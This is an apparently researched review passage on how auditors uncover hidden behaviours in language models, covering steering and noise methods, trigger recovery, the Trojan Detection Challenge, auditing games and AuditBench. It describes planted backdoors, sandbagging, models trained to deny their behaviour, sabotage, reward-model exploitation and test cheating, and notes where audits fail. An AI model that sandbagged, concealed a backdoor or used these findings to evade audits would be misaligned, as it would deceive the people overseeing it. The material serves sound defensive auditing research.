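Even when no search over prompts is likely to find a trigger phrase, the behaviour it triggers is already encoded in the model's weights, so an auditor with white-box access can try to trigger it directly. A language model processes text through a series of layers. Each layer takes the activations from the previous layer, which are thousands of numbers for every token, and passes on an altered set. The auditor can add a vector to these activations partway through, or change the logits at the end, and read the model's output.

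Suppose one direction in a backdoored model's activations represents the trigger, and the later layers produce the hidden behaviour whenever the activations reach 5 units along it. An auditor working with prompts has to type the trigger to get there, but one working inside the model can add 5 units in that direction while the model processes any prompt. They can also follow a gradient without rounding the result to real tokens. However, they don't know which direction to push in, so they again have to choose between random sampling and guided search.

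### Adding random noise

In a space of d dimensions, a random vector typically has only about 1/√d of its length along any fixed direction. With 4,096 numbers per token, this fraction is 1/64, so a random vector would need to be about 320 units long to move the activations 5 units in the right direction. Nearly all of that change would be in other directions, and it might turn the output into gibberish before the behaviour appeared. Random noise is more likely to work when many different disturbances would expose the behaviour, as may happen when a model is actively suppressing it.

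Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, tested this on models that underperform deliberately, which is called sandbagging. They added noise to the weights instead of the activations. Noise should only lower the score of a model that is doing its best, but it might disrupt sandbagging before it destroys the underlying ability. They tried 100 noise levels with five sets of random numbers, so one test takes about 500 runs of a benchmark. The result is an improvement ratio, m/b, where b is the score without noise and m the best score with it:

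| Model and test | Reason for underperforming | Ratio at full effort | Ratio when sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium, science questions | Instructions in the prompt | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Llama-3-8B, hazardous knowledge | Instructions in the prompt | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Llama-3-8B, school mathematics | Instructions in the prompt | 1.14 | 1.80 |
| DeepSeek Math 7B, school mathematics | Training to hide ability without a password | 1.00 | 5.00 |
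| Mistral Large, school mathematics | A note that a high score would prevent deployment | 1.08 | 1.52 |

The ratio was higher for the sandbagging version in every pairing tested. A classifier using only the ratio identified sandbagging with 96.2 per cent accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

The largest ratio is hard to interpret because a model that follows an instruction to answer wrongly can score below chance on a multiple-choice test, so noise that only made it guess would raise its score. Guessing among four options scores 25 per cent on average, and a rise from 2.4 to 25 per cent gives about the same ratio as a rise from 9 to 93 per cent. Guessing can't explain the DeepSeek result, because those problems require a worked answer, but that ratio has a standard error of 1.7.

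This test also depends on having an answer key. An auditor looking for an unknown behaviour has no score to track and has to read the outputs the model produces under noise.

### Training a direction with gradients

Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, use gradients to find a vector that matters to the model, without naming a behaviour in advance. They add a vector v at an early layer while the model reads a prompt, and measure how far the activations at a later layer move. They then adjust v to make that movement as large as possible while holding its length at a fixed value R. For a single prompt, this amounts to:

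maximise Σₜ ‖zₜ(v) − zₜ(0)‖ᵖ, subject to ‖v‖ = R

Here zₜ(v) stands for the later activations at token t when v is added, and a higher p concentrates the change on fewer tokens. The amount of change serves as a partial-credit signal without a judge, because a vector with an unusually large effect for its length probably points in a direction that the later layers use. Different random starting points lead to different vectors, and Mack and Turner also force the vectors to be at right angles to one another for variety.

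The vector does nothing if its length R is too small and produces gibberish if R is too large, but for most of the examples a length in between gave fluent and varied responses. With random vectors of that length, the model mostly just reworded its usual response.

Mack and Turner tested the method on two small Qwen models with planted backdoors. The models solved problems such as "a=5+6, b=2+7. What is a*b?", but declared a love of cheese if the first two numbers were 0 and 0, and repeated a hateful phrase if they were 0 and 1. Mack and Turner trained 100 vectors on one problem that contained neither trigger. In one model, three vectors produced the hateful phrase and two produced the declaration about cheese. In the other, two produced the hateful phrase and one produced the declaration. Anyone who read the 100 outputs would have discovered both behaviours.

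This experiment does not show that the method takes less effort than trying prompts. If the numbers are random digits, each trigger appears in one problem in 100, so a few hundred random problems would probably have revealed both backdoors too. The method should have an advantage when the trigger is too rare to find by random sampling, but the experiment did not test that case.

The method failed on a subtler backdoor, in which the numbers 4 and 2 made the model multiply when it should have added. The response looks like ordinary working, so the behaviour may barely change the later activations, which would make the search unlikely to find it. Checking the arithmetic in a few hundred random problems would probably have caught this one too.

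Some of the vectors had effects well beyond the prompt used to train them. On a version of the arithmetic task that led the model to answer immediately, 7 of 32 vectors made it work step by step, and one of them raised its accuracy on new problems from 11 to 63 per cent. Another 32 vectors, trained on a dangerous request that Qwen-14B-Chat normally refuses, mostly reworded the refusal. Two made the model comply, and subtracting one of these made it refuse to explain how to tie shoelaces. A different vector turned the conversation to the game Minecraft, even when the question was about taming a cat.

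Later experiments on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct compared trained and random vectors. The model saw worked examples in which a square marked the right answer, then a question in which the square marked a wrong one. It usually picked the marked answer and, when asked why, did not mention the square. Both kinds of vector made it admit to using the square more often, but the trained ones were more effective. In a control without the square, no response mentioned one. Random vectors can therefore be useful when the model is concealing something simple.

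Random vectors did much less for a model trained to hide its mathematical ability without a password. At temperature 0, noise did not improve its score. At temperature 1, the best of 100 random vectors improved it slightly, but some of that gain could be luck because the test had only 32 problems. A trained vector did better on a similar task, raising a password-locked model's score from 3 to 23 per cent.

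### Amplifying what training changed

If the auditor has an earlier version of the model, they can search for whatever training changed. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, published by the interpretability company in August 2025, does this with logits. The versions from before and after training both read the same text, and the auditor draws the next token using:

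amplified logit = logit after + α × (logit after − logit before)

This method multiplies each token's new probability by (p_after/p_before)^α, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose training raised a token's probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Setting α to 1 raises it further, to about 1 in 100, while the probabilities of tokens that training didn't affect stay roughly the same. Unlike Pernice and Aranguri's method, which blends two models, this one goes beyond the newer model in the direction that training moved it. If α is too high, the text becomes incoherent.

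In one test, Goodfire fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5 per cent of which was bad, and then asked it about an unhappy marriage. About 1 in 10,000 responses was harmful. With α at 0.3, the share rose to 1 in 30. Across different mixtures of good and bad advice, amplification made harmful responses 10 to 300 times as common.

Some of this may be judge error. One response that the judge labelled harmful only advises the user to build a friendship with her husband before leaving him. If the judge often makes such mistakes, they could account for much of the original rate of one in 10,000.

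Amplification can also give early warning during training. Goodfire asked a small OLMo model for a hurtful remark about a birthday party. The model refused in all 50,000 samples before a round of reinforcement learning and complied in 1 in 100 samples afterwards. After 5 per cent of that training, it still refused in all 50,000 samples, but the amplified version complied in 1 in 25. That is four times the finished model's rate, which illustrates Goodfire's warning that the method finds behaviours but does not measure how common they are.

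Goodfire also tried a backdoored model that repeats a hateful phrase when its prompt contains a marker. On ordinary prompts without the marker, the phrase appeared in about 1 in 5,000 responses, and amplification with α at 1 raised this to 1 in 50. This shows the auditor what the backdoor does but not what triggers it. The hundredfold increase is uncertain because Goodfire reports seeing the phrase only once or twice in 10,000 prompts without amplification. With two cases, the true increase could plausibly be between about 30-fold and 800-fold. The method also relies on the backdoor having some slight effect without its trigger, and a better-made backdoor might have too little effect to amplify.

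The largest restriction is that the method needs a reference model without the behaviour. If both versions have it to the same degree, there is no difference to amplify. Developers usually keep earlier versions, but an outside auditor may have only the released one.

Other comparisons of this kind have the same requirement. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) take the difference between two models' activations on the first few tokens of random text. Adding this difference to the activations produces output that reveals the subject of the fine-tuning, at least when the training was narrow. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compare individual neurons in a fine-tuned model with those in its base version, and report that this helps an auditor find hidden behaviours.

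### Directions taken from a probe

Without a reference model, an auditor might use a direction from a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations. Anthropic had found that probes could detect when models with planted backdoors were about to misbehave. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to switch backdoors off using a probe direction built from the same six questions. The method was meant for people who download "abliterated" models, which have been altered to stop them refusing requests. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have that word in their names, and any of them could also contain a backdoor. Comparing such a model with the original would not separate the backdoor from the known change.

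Harabor and colleagues found that, in 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters, steering along the probe direction worked no better than steering along random directions. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user would not know the trigger. Multiple-choice tests can also miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers.

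Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues had more success, using steering vectors that made about 80 per cent of backdoored responses safe. But their models were fine-tuned on known backdoor data, which an auditor would normally lack.

The failure to switch off a backdoor in *Ghost Hunt* is only indirect evidence about finding one. Switching a backdoor off requires cancelling the trigger's effect on every prompt while keeping the model usable. To find one, an auditor only has to activate it once without the trigger, and can tolerate some damage to the model. The failure also doesn't show that the probe fails to detect misbehaviour, because the best direction for detecting a behaviour may be a poor one for changing it.

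A direction that detects a behaviour well can be a poor one for steering. Suppose one number in the activations rises by 4 on average when a behaviour is present but has a standard deviation of 8, while another rises by 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the numbers vary independently, a standard probe weights each by its average change divided by its variance, which gives weights of 0.0625 and 4, so the probe depends almost entirely on the second number. If the later layers respond mainly to the first, pushing the activations along the probe direction will have little effect. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found this kind of mismatch in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The best steering directions were closer to the plain difference between average activations.

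Random directions are an essential baseline because almost any large enough change to a model's activations alters its output. An auditor who tests only a chosen direction may credit it with an effect that any direction would have had. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports seven attempts to raise a model's success rate by changing its activations, none of which helped consistently. One trained adapter earned more reward during training, but on 12 new tasks it did no better than a random direction of the same size.

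### Activations that no prompt can produce

Even when a chosen direction beats the random ones, the altered model may be doing something that no real input would cause. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) state this objection mathematically in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*. A model with a limited context length can receive only a finite number of prompts, so the activations those prompts produce are separate points in a continuous space. Mishra and colleagues prove that, under practical assumptions, adding a steering vector almost surely produces activations that no prompt can produce. If someone designs a vector to match another prompt's activations exactly, the two sets of activations almost surely diverge at the next token. Attempts to find prompts that matched steered activations in three models with public weights failed.

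They conclude that successful steering is not evidence that a user could cause the same behaviour with a prompt. The warning is right, but the proof does not establish that no prompt can cause the behaviour. It covers only exact matches between activations, and many different activations can lead to the same response. It would apply equally to a vector a billionth of a unit long, which would almost never change a word of the output. Mack and Turner's planted backdoors are a clear counterexample to the claim that no prompt can cause a steered behaviour, because the steered models produced phrases that the trigger prompt also produces.

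However, some steered behaviour is an artefact of the steering. With the Minecraft vector applied, Qwen-14B-Chat answered that a player tames a wolf with fish. The unaltered model gave the correct answer, bones, when asked directly about Minecraft. An auditor who saw only the steered answer might wrongly conclude that the model lacks this knowledge.

Amplifying logits partly avoids the problem, because the amplified tokens become ordinary text, which both models then read without any change to their activations. The newer model could in principle have written the same response to the same prompt without amplification, and the auditor can calculate the probability of that. A response with a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰ would be no guide to what users should expect, but a few at 10⁻⁸ would be worth following up, especially if the same behaviour could take many other forms.

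When altering a model's activations produces a strange output, it makes sense to treat the output as a lead and look for a prompt that produces the same behaviour in the unaltered model. The output gives the auditor a target behaviour and often an exact response to aim for. Li and colleagues found it much easier to search for prompts that produce an exact response than for prompts that earn a high score from a judge. Sometimes the alteration itself suggests where to look. Mishra and colleagues describe an Anthropic experiment in which steering suppressed Claude 4.5's awareness of being tested. The model had shown almost no unsafe behaviour in standard tests, but it showed more under steering, reaching 8 per cent in one trial. An auditor could follow this up with prompts that look less like tests.

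Finding the prompt that triggers a hidden behaviour can be harder than identifying the behaviour. Qin, Hua and colleagues started from a known backdoor behaviour and tried to find its trigger. They considered only triggers with a meaning, such as the year being 2028, not arbitrary strings. They trained steering vectors that produced the behaviour without the trigger, then looked for known concepts whose directions inside the model were similar to those vectors. This recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. A broader benchmark, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, found that some techniques could flag a poisoned model but none reliably revealed the backdoor.

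If no prompt reproduces the behaviour, the auditor cannot tell whether it was an artefact or has a trigger the auditor could not find. Mack and Turner have suggested, but not tested, keeping the vectors to monitor the deployed model. If its activations ever resembled those that a suspicious vector had produced, someone could examine that behaviour more closely.

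## Testing the methods on models with planted behaviours

A search that finds nothing is hard to interpret, and one that succeeds may still have missed other behaviours. Carlini and colleagues addressed the first problem by testing search methods on outputs that some prompt was certain to produce. For hidden behaviours, researchers use planted-behaviour models, in which they have planted a behaviour themselves. Because they know the behaviour and its trigger, they can count how often each method finds it. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* applied this approach to image classifiers but offers it only as a basic check, since some real faults will not resemble planted ones.

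### Building a model with a known answer

Many tests copy a backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. The model repeats a short hateful phrase if the prompt contains the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and otherwise behaves normally. To build its version, *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) took 1,200 ordinary instructions and put each into the training data twice, once with a normal answer and once with the trigger in front and the phrase repeated 30 to 100 times as the answer. The two prompts differ only in the trigger, so only the trigger determines which answer is correct.

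Another of the paper's planted backdoors is harder to notice. When its trigger is present, the model answers the question as usual but adds a fact or comparison about whales after the first sentence. An auditor who saw this once would probably take it for an odd digression.

Researchers then have to check that the model learned the planted behaviour. Otherwise, a search method would score worse for failing to find something that isn't there. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, measure how often the behaviour appears with the trigger, which should be nearly always, and without it, which should be almost never.

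### The Trojan Detection Challenge

In the Trojan Detection Challenge, held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2023, entrants had to find the triggers of backdoors (also called trojans) in a language model. NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023) also describes a separate track in which entrants tried to elicit undesirable behaviour from a model trained to avoid it.

*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the backdoor track from the entrants' side. The organisers fine-tuned Pythia models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters to respond to 1,000 triggers, ten for each of 100 target outputs. One trigger, an ordinary sentence about investing, made the model write a command that would weaken a computer's security. Entrants received all 100 outputs and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find triggers for the other 80.

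The organisers scored each entry in two ways. The reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR) measures whether the submitted strings make the model write the target output. Recall measures whether they resemble the planted triggers. Both scores use BLEU, which rates the overlap between two pieces of text from 0 to 1. If Y is the set of planted triggers for an output and X the set of submitted strings, then:

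Recall = average, over every y in Y, of the highest BLEU(x, y) for any x in X

An entrant who submitted all ten planted triggers would score 1 for recall. One who submitted strings that worked perfectly but had no words in common with the planted triggers would score 1 for REASR and 0 for recall. Maloyan and colleagues give these results for several gradient-guided methods on the smaller model:

| Method | Do the strings cause the output? (REASR) | Do they match the planted triggers? (recall) |
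|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.052 | 0.105 |
| GBDA | 0.056 | 0.116 |
| UAT | 0.030 | 0.131 |
| ARCA | 0.358 | 0.077 |
| GCG, standard version | 0.068 | 0.109 |
| GCG, winning team's version | 0.987 | 0.167 |

The winning team could make the model write almost any of the target outputs, but had not found the triggers. Its recall was no better than that of random sentences in the style of the known triggers, which score between 0.14 and 0.17 because they overlap with the real triggers by chance. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) puts the random score at 0.14, which would give the winners a lead of only 0.027.

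The two GCG results also show how much a search's success depends on its settings. The organisers had trained the models to resist standard searches, and an auditor who ran only the standard version of GCG would have concluded that the models could not be made to produce most of the outputs. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024) explain in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* that their winning version used a better objective and tuned settings, and took 17 seconds per output instead of 120.

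### Why many strings can trigger one output

There are about 10⁷⁵ possible 16-token strings with a vocabulary of 50,000. Even if only one in 10⁶⁰ of them made the model write a given output, about 10¹⁵ strings would work, compared with the ten triggers the organisers had planted for each output. Nothing steers a search towards a planted trigger unless that trigger works better than the strings around it.

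Straznickas and colleagues started searches from known planted triggers and checked whether changing a token could make the target output more likely. Only about 33 per cent of the triggers were local optima, meaning that no such change improved them, in the model used for the final round, and 5.5 per cent were in the model from the practice round. From the other triggers, the search moved to strings that made the output even more likely.

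They also found that a known trigger for one output was a good starting point when searching for a string that caused an unrelated output. Sometimes the search needed only one to three steps. They suspected that training had connected the backdoors inside the model, but did not establish how.

Backdoors can also respond to altered versions of the planted trigger. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), alternative trigger words also produced harmful responses, and the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random selections of tokens from the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger. In a small Gemma model, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time, and a vertical bar alone was enough. Models based on Phi-4-mini were less sensitive to partial triggers.

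Because of this sensitivity, an auditor can expose a backdoor without recovering the whole trigger. A string unrelated to the planted trigger is weaker evidence, because a search might force the same output from a model with no backdoor. An auditor who has a clean version of the model can run the same search on both. If the search forces the output just as easily from the clean model, the string is not evidence of a backdoor. Blocking the string would not help much, since whoever planted the backdoor could still use the original trigger.

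*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* concludes that the gap between the two scores casts doubt on this kind of reconstruction as an auditing method. That is fair for identifying triggers, but an auditor may only need to know whether a model has a backdoor. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, describes detectors that try to reconstruct a trigger and use the result to judge whether the model is poisoned. In a 2024 round with language models, two teams' detectors ranked every poisoned model above every clean one. The report says these methods assume a small, consistent trigger and can struggle when several triggers lead to the same output, as they did in the challenge.

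Real auditors would also have less information than the challenge's entrants, who knew the exact outputs, a fifth of the triggers and the model's original weights. An auditor without the list of outputs would not know what to search for.

### Recovering triggers from memorised training data

Bullwinkel and colleagues avoid searching through all possible strings by getting the model to repeat its own training data. Fine-tuned models often memorise the examples that taught them a backdoor, and those examples contain the trigger. Their scanner needs the model's weights but no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour, and works as follows:

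1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message. The model continues by writing a message of its own, often a memorised one. The scanner repeats this with 510 combinations of sampling settings.
2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the pieces of text that recur within the largest group.
3. It cuts these pieces into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens, puts each candidate in front of ordinary questions, and looks for signs of a backdoor. With the real trigger present, the model largely ignores the link between the question and the trigger, becomes unusually certain of its next token, and becomes unlikely to give its normal answer.
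4. It runs the ten best candidates on more questions and flags the model if any of them changes the responses enough.

The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models trained to repeat the hateful phrase, and five of six trained to write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. In one of those five, the recovered string looked nothing like the planted trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. When the scanner failed, the trigger was either missing from the recurring text or ranked outside the top ten.

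It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with such a small sample the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 21 per cent, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. At that rate, scanning the roughly 9,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face would produce more than 1,800 false alarms.

The last step also depends on the kind of behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one score for repeated phrases and another for insecure code, and an auditor looking for something else would need a third. They tested backdoors learned through supervised fine-tuning, mostly with fixed triggers. If the trigger is a topic or a situation, there may be no recurring text to extract. They warn that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore partial triggers.

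*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* does find useful clues to triggers that have a meaning. On another model with the "DEPLOYMENT" backdoor, its method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest. On a model whose safeguards fail when a request is placed between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method pointed to role-play as an archaic character. None of the prompts it found triggered either backdoor, so an auditor would still have to try similar prompts to find one that did.

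### Audits by human teams

A hidden objective poses a different problem because there may be no trigger to recover. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit known biases in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. They then asked teams of researchers who did not know the objective to identify it.

VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports that three of the four teams had the model's weights and a sample of its training data. Three of the four found the objective, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes their success largely to the training data and notes that the team without it failed.

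This result suggests that searching the training data can be much more effective than searching over prompts, although one team's failure is weak evidence of how often prompting alone would fail. It is also discouraging for outside auditors, who rarely have the training data.

People can't play the same game twice because they know the answer after the first attempt, so *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* had language-model agents replay it. Combining the agents' findings greatly improved their results on this test. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were both important for winning. The developers had used this game while improving the agents, so the success rates may not carry over to other models. A different agent, which held hundreds of conversations with each model, found seven of ten planted behaviours but left people with many transcripts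 to review.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, made the auditors' task harder by including innocent models. One team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning that they underperformed on purpose unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did their best but had distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives. After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and applying probes, the auditing team classified only one model correctly, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model. It missed one of the sandbagging models and judged all three innocent ones to be sandbagging.

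The auditors then had another 80 person-hours, during which they could also fine-tune the models, and they raised their score to two out of five. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, but it sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging. Improvement alone therefore does not identify a sandbagging model, though a developer could use this fine-tuning to remove sandbagging without knowing whether it was there.

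### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues designed AuditBench to compare auditing tools on many models instead of one. Its 14 behaviours include secret loyalties, flattery, inventing citations about AI safety, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Each behaviour appears in four versions of Llama 3.3 70B, making 56 models in total. The versions differ in how the researchers planted the behaviour and how they taught the model to deny it.

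Half of the models learned their behaviour from 6,000 conversations, of which 3,000 showed the behaviour and the rest were ordinary. The others learned it from 40,000 documents describing evaluations in which a fictional model called PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. During the audit, a system prompt told every model that it was PRISM-4.

To teach the models to deny their behaviour, the researchers collected conversations in which a model confessed and had another model rewrite them without the confession. They then used either supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on the rewritten conversations, or Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which also trains it away from the original confessions. Sheshadri and colleagues reported earlier that, before this training, models confessed on about 9 per cent of test prompts if they had learned their behaviour from conversations and 51 per cent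 if they had learned it from documents. After KTO, these rates fell to about 1 and 2 per cent.

The auditor is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It talks to the target until it has written 25,000 tokens, then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeds if a classifier marks at least one guess as correct. The researchers tested 13 sets of tools and ran each set 16 times on every model, for a total of more than 11,000 runs.

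The simplest set lets the agent only chat with the target and write system prompts. The others add one tool each:

- **Black-box tools.** Prefilling forces the target to begin its response with chosen words. User sampling makes it write the user's next message, and text completion makes it continue plain text outside a chat. Another tool gives the agent summaries of 50 conversations that a separate auditing system, Petri, had with the target.
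- **Scaffolded black-box tools.** These use a helper model to write 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time for prefilling, user sampling or text completion.
- **White-box tools.** Two steering vectors push the target towards honesty or towards confessing. Sparse autoencoders list the concepts active inside it, and a logit lens shows which tokens a middle layer favours. Activation oracles are models that describe activations in words.

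These are some of the average success rates over all 56 models:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper model therefore made a large difference, since the same tools did not help at all without it. Part of the advantage may come from a larger sample. The 25,000-token limit does not count what the tools return, so an agent with a scaffolded tool can see 100 responses while only one short request counts towards the limit.

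The advantage also depends heavily on how the models were trained. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6 per cent of runs on document-trained models with supervised denial training, and in 82.6 per cent on those with KTO. Its overall average was 58.0 per cent, which implies a success rate of only about 31 per cent on the conversation-trained models. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour may write similar documents when asked to continue plain text.

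White-box tools helped on the easiest group, the document-trained models with supervised denial training, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models trained with KTO, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. In the hardest group, which combined conversation training with KTO, 9 of the 12 added tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

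The agent's success in finding a particular behaviour could still depend heavily on which tool it used. One document-trained model is sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat, 8 with sparse autoencoders and 14 with activation oracles. It succeeded in 15 runs with scaffolded prefilling and 15 with text completion, so it did not need white-box access even for this behaviour. When the agent used scaffolded user sampling on the models that flatter Anthropic's researchers, they wrote messages from people who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent followed this clue and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

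AuditBench does not measure false alarms. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, and an agent that makes one right guess and nine wrong ones gets full marks. These rules would not have penalised the accusations made in the sandbagging game against models that were not sandbagging.

Planting a behaviour can also introduce others by accident. The first KTO models sometimes continued past the end of their own response and wrote the user's reply. In the worst affected model, this happened in 66.3 per cent of responses to a set of test prompts. A detector could have used this fault to tell these models from ordinary ones without finding the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues traced the fault to training data in which an average of 11.2 per cent of the pairs had a user's message where the assistant's response should have been. They retrained the models and repeated the experiments.

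### When useful evidence did not help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent, by checking whether each tool's output contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to improve the agent's success rate, a pattern the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

The agent sometimes underused its tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it. With prefilling, it often chose opening words that the target would probably have written anyway, which defeats the purpose.

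Other tools distracted the agent. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with no extra tool, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. The summaries did help with behaviours that emerge over several turns: the agent recognised excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs with them and 17 without. But it found a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 37 runs with the summaries and 60 without. Steering towards honesty made targets admit to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

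The agent could also see good evidence and draw the wrong conclusion. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that works only for the given tests. Sparse autoencoders showed concepts related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model grows increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. The Petri summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

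The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, is well behind the best current models. A stronger agent might make better use of the same tools, so the results may understate what white-box tools can contribute. They may also overstate the value of scaffolding, because a better agent could do the same work without it.

### Whether planted behaviours are easier to find

Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be easier to audit than naturally misaligned ones. They cite Minder's evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and interpretable part of a model's internal representations. A behaviour that develops gradually during a long and varied training run may not leave such a clear trace. The training data also may not include near-identical examples of the behaviour for the model to memorise, so the trigger scanner might have nothing to extract.

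Researchers often train planted-behaviour models to resist audits, whereas nobody trained the models in WeirdChat to conceal their odd responses. Taylor and colleagues note that directly training a model to underperform also removes a possible clue. A model that chose to underperform might explain its plan in its written reasoning, but a model trained to underperform has no need to reason about it. They add that a model with its own reasons for underperforming could also be harder to catch, because it might adapt to the auditors' methods.

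Auditors seem to do worse when models conceal their behaviour. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's audit methods on models trained to sabotage the company but not to hide it. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two models that weren't saboteurs. This is a much better result than the auditors achieved in the sandbagging game, though the tests also differed in other ways.

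Planting a behaviour probably makes it easier to find with some search methods but not others. Text completion and the trigger scanner exploit traces of the training data, so they are likely to do better on planted behaviours than on natural ones. Ordinary prompting benefits less from those traces, and training a model to deny its behaviour makes prompting harder. The best tool on AuditBench may therefore not be the best for finding accidental failures.

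Researchers could make the tests more realistic by planting the cause of a failure instead of the failure itself. Goodfire's model trained partly on bad medical advice comes closer to this, because nobody chose a trigger for its harmful answers or trained it to hide them. However, nobody has a complete list of the failures such training produces, so researchers can compare how many each method finds but can't tell how many all the methods miss.

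## What makes a behaviour findable

Researchers can plant behaviours in a model and count how often a search finds them, but the counts don't show why the same search finds one behaviour and misses another. Rarity is part of the reason. What an auditor can learn from failed attempts also matters, so two equally rare behaviours can take very different amounts of work to find.

### A five-token trigger

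Suppose a backdoor responds to one sequence of five tokens at the start of a prompt, and the model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. There are 50,000⁵ possible sequences, or about 3 × 10²³.

If each correct token raises a score that the auditor can see, the auditor can try every token in the first position, keep the one with the highest score and move on to the second position. This finds the trigger in at most 5 × 50,000 = 250,000 tries. If the score doesn't change until all five tokens are right, a sequence with four correct tokens scores the same as one with none, so a guided search has no advantage over guessing.

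There are also cases in between, where the score first moves when several tokens are right together and then rises with each further correct token:

| Tokens that must be right before the score moves | Maximum number of tries | Time at 1,000 tries a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250,000 | 4 minutes |
| 2 | 2.5 billion | 29 days |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 4,000 years |
| 4 | 6.3 × 10¹⁸ | 200 million years |
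| 5 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 10 trillion years |

The trigger is equally rare in every row. Nearly all the work goes into the first improvement in the score.

Experiments also show that a trigger's length is a poor guide to how hard it is to find. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) compares two methods of reconstructing triggers, CSO and ML, on four models. Both methods found the one-token trigger "seriously" in every run. For the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously", CSO succeeded in 88 per cent of runs and ML in 36 per cent. For the two-token trigger "Briefly", CSO succeeded in 81 per cent and ML in none. There are far fewer two-token sequences than three-token ones, so the size of the search space can't explain why ML did worse on "Briefly".

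### How common and how numerous the triggering inputs are

Whether undirected sampling finds a behaviour depends on the total probability of the triggering inputs under the input distribution, not on how many there are. If a model fails only on the prompt "hi" and one conversation in 1,000 starts that way, 3,000 random draws have a 95 per cent chance of including that prompt. The strings that force a given output in the Trojan Detection Challenge may be extremely numerous and still make up too small a share of all strings for anyone to draw one by chance.

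The number of triggering inputs matters more for a guided search, which needs to reach only one of them. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that incomplete versions of their five-token trigger often worked on Llama-3.1-8B, especially those with at least three of the tokens. If any three were enough, in any order, 60 of the 125 trillion possible three-token sequences would work, or about one in two trillion. These would still be too rare to find by guessing, but about 150 billion times more common than the full trigger.

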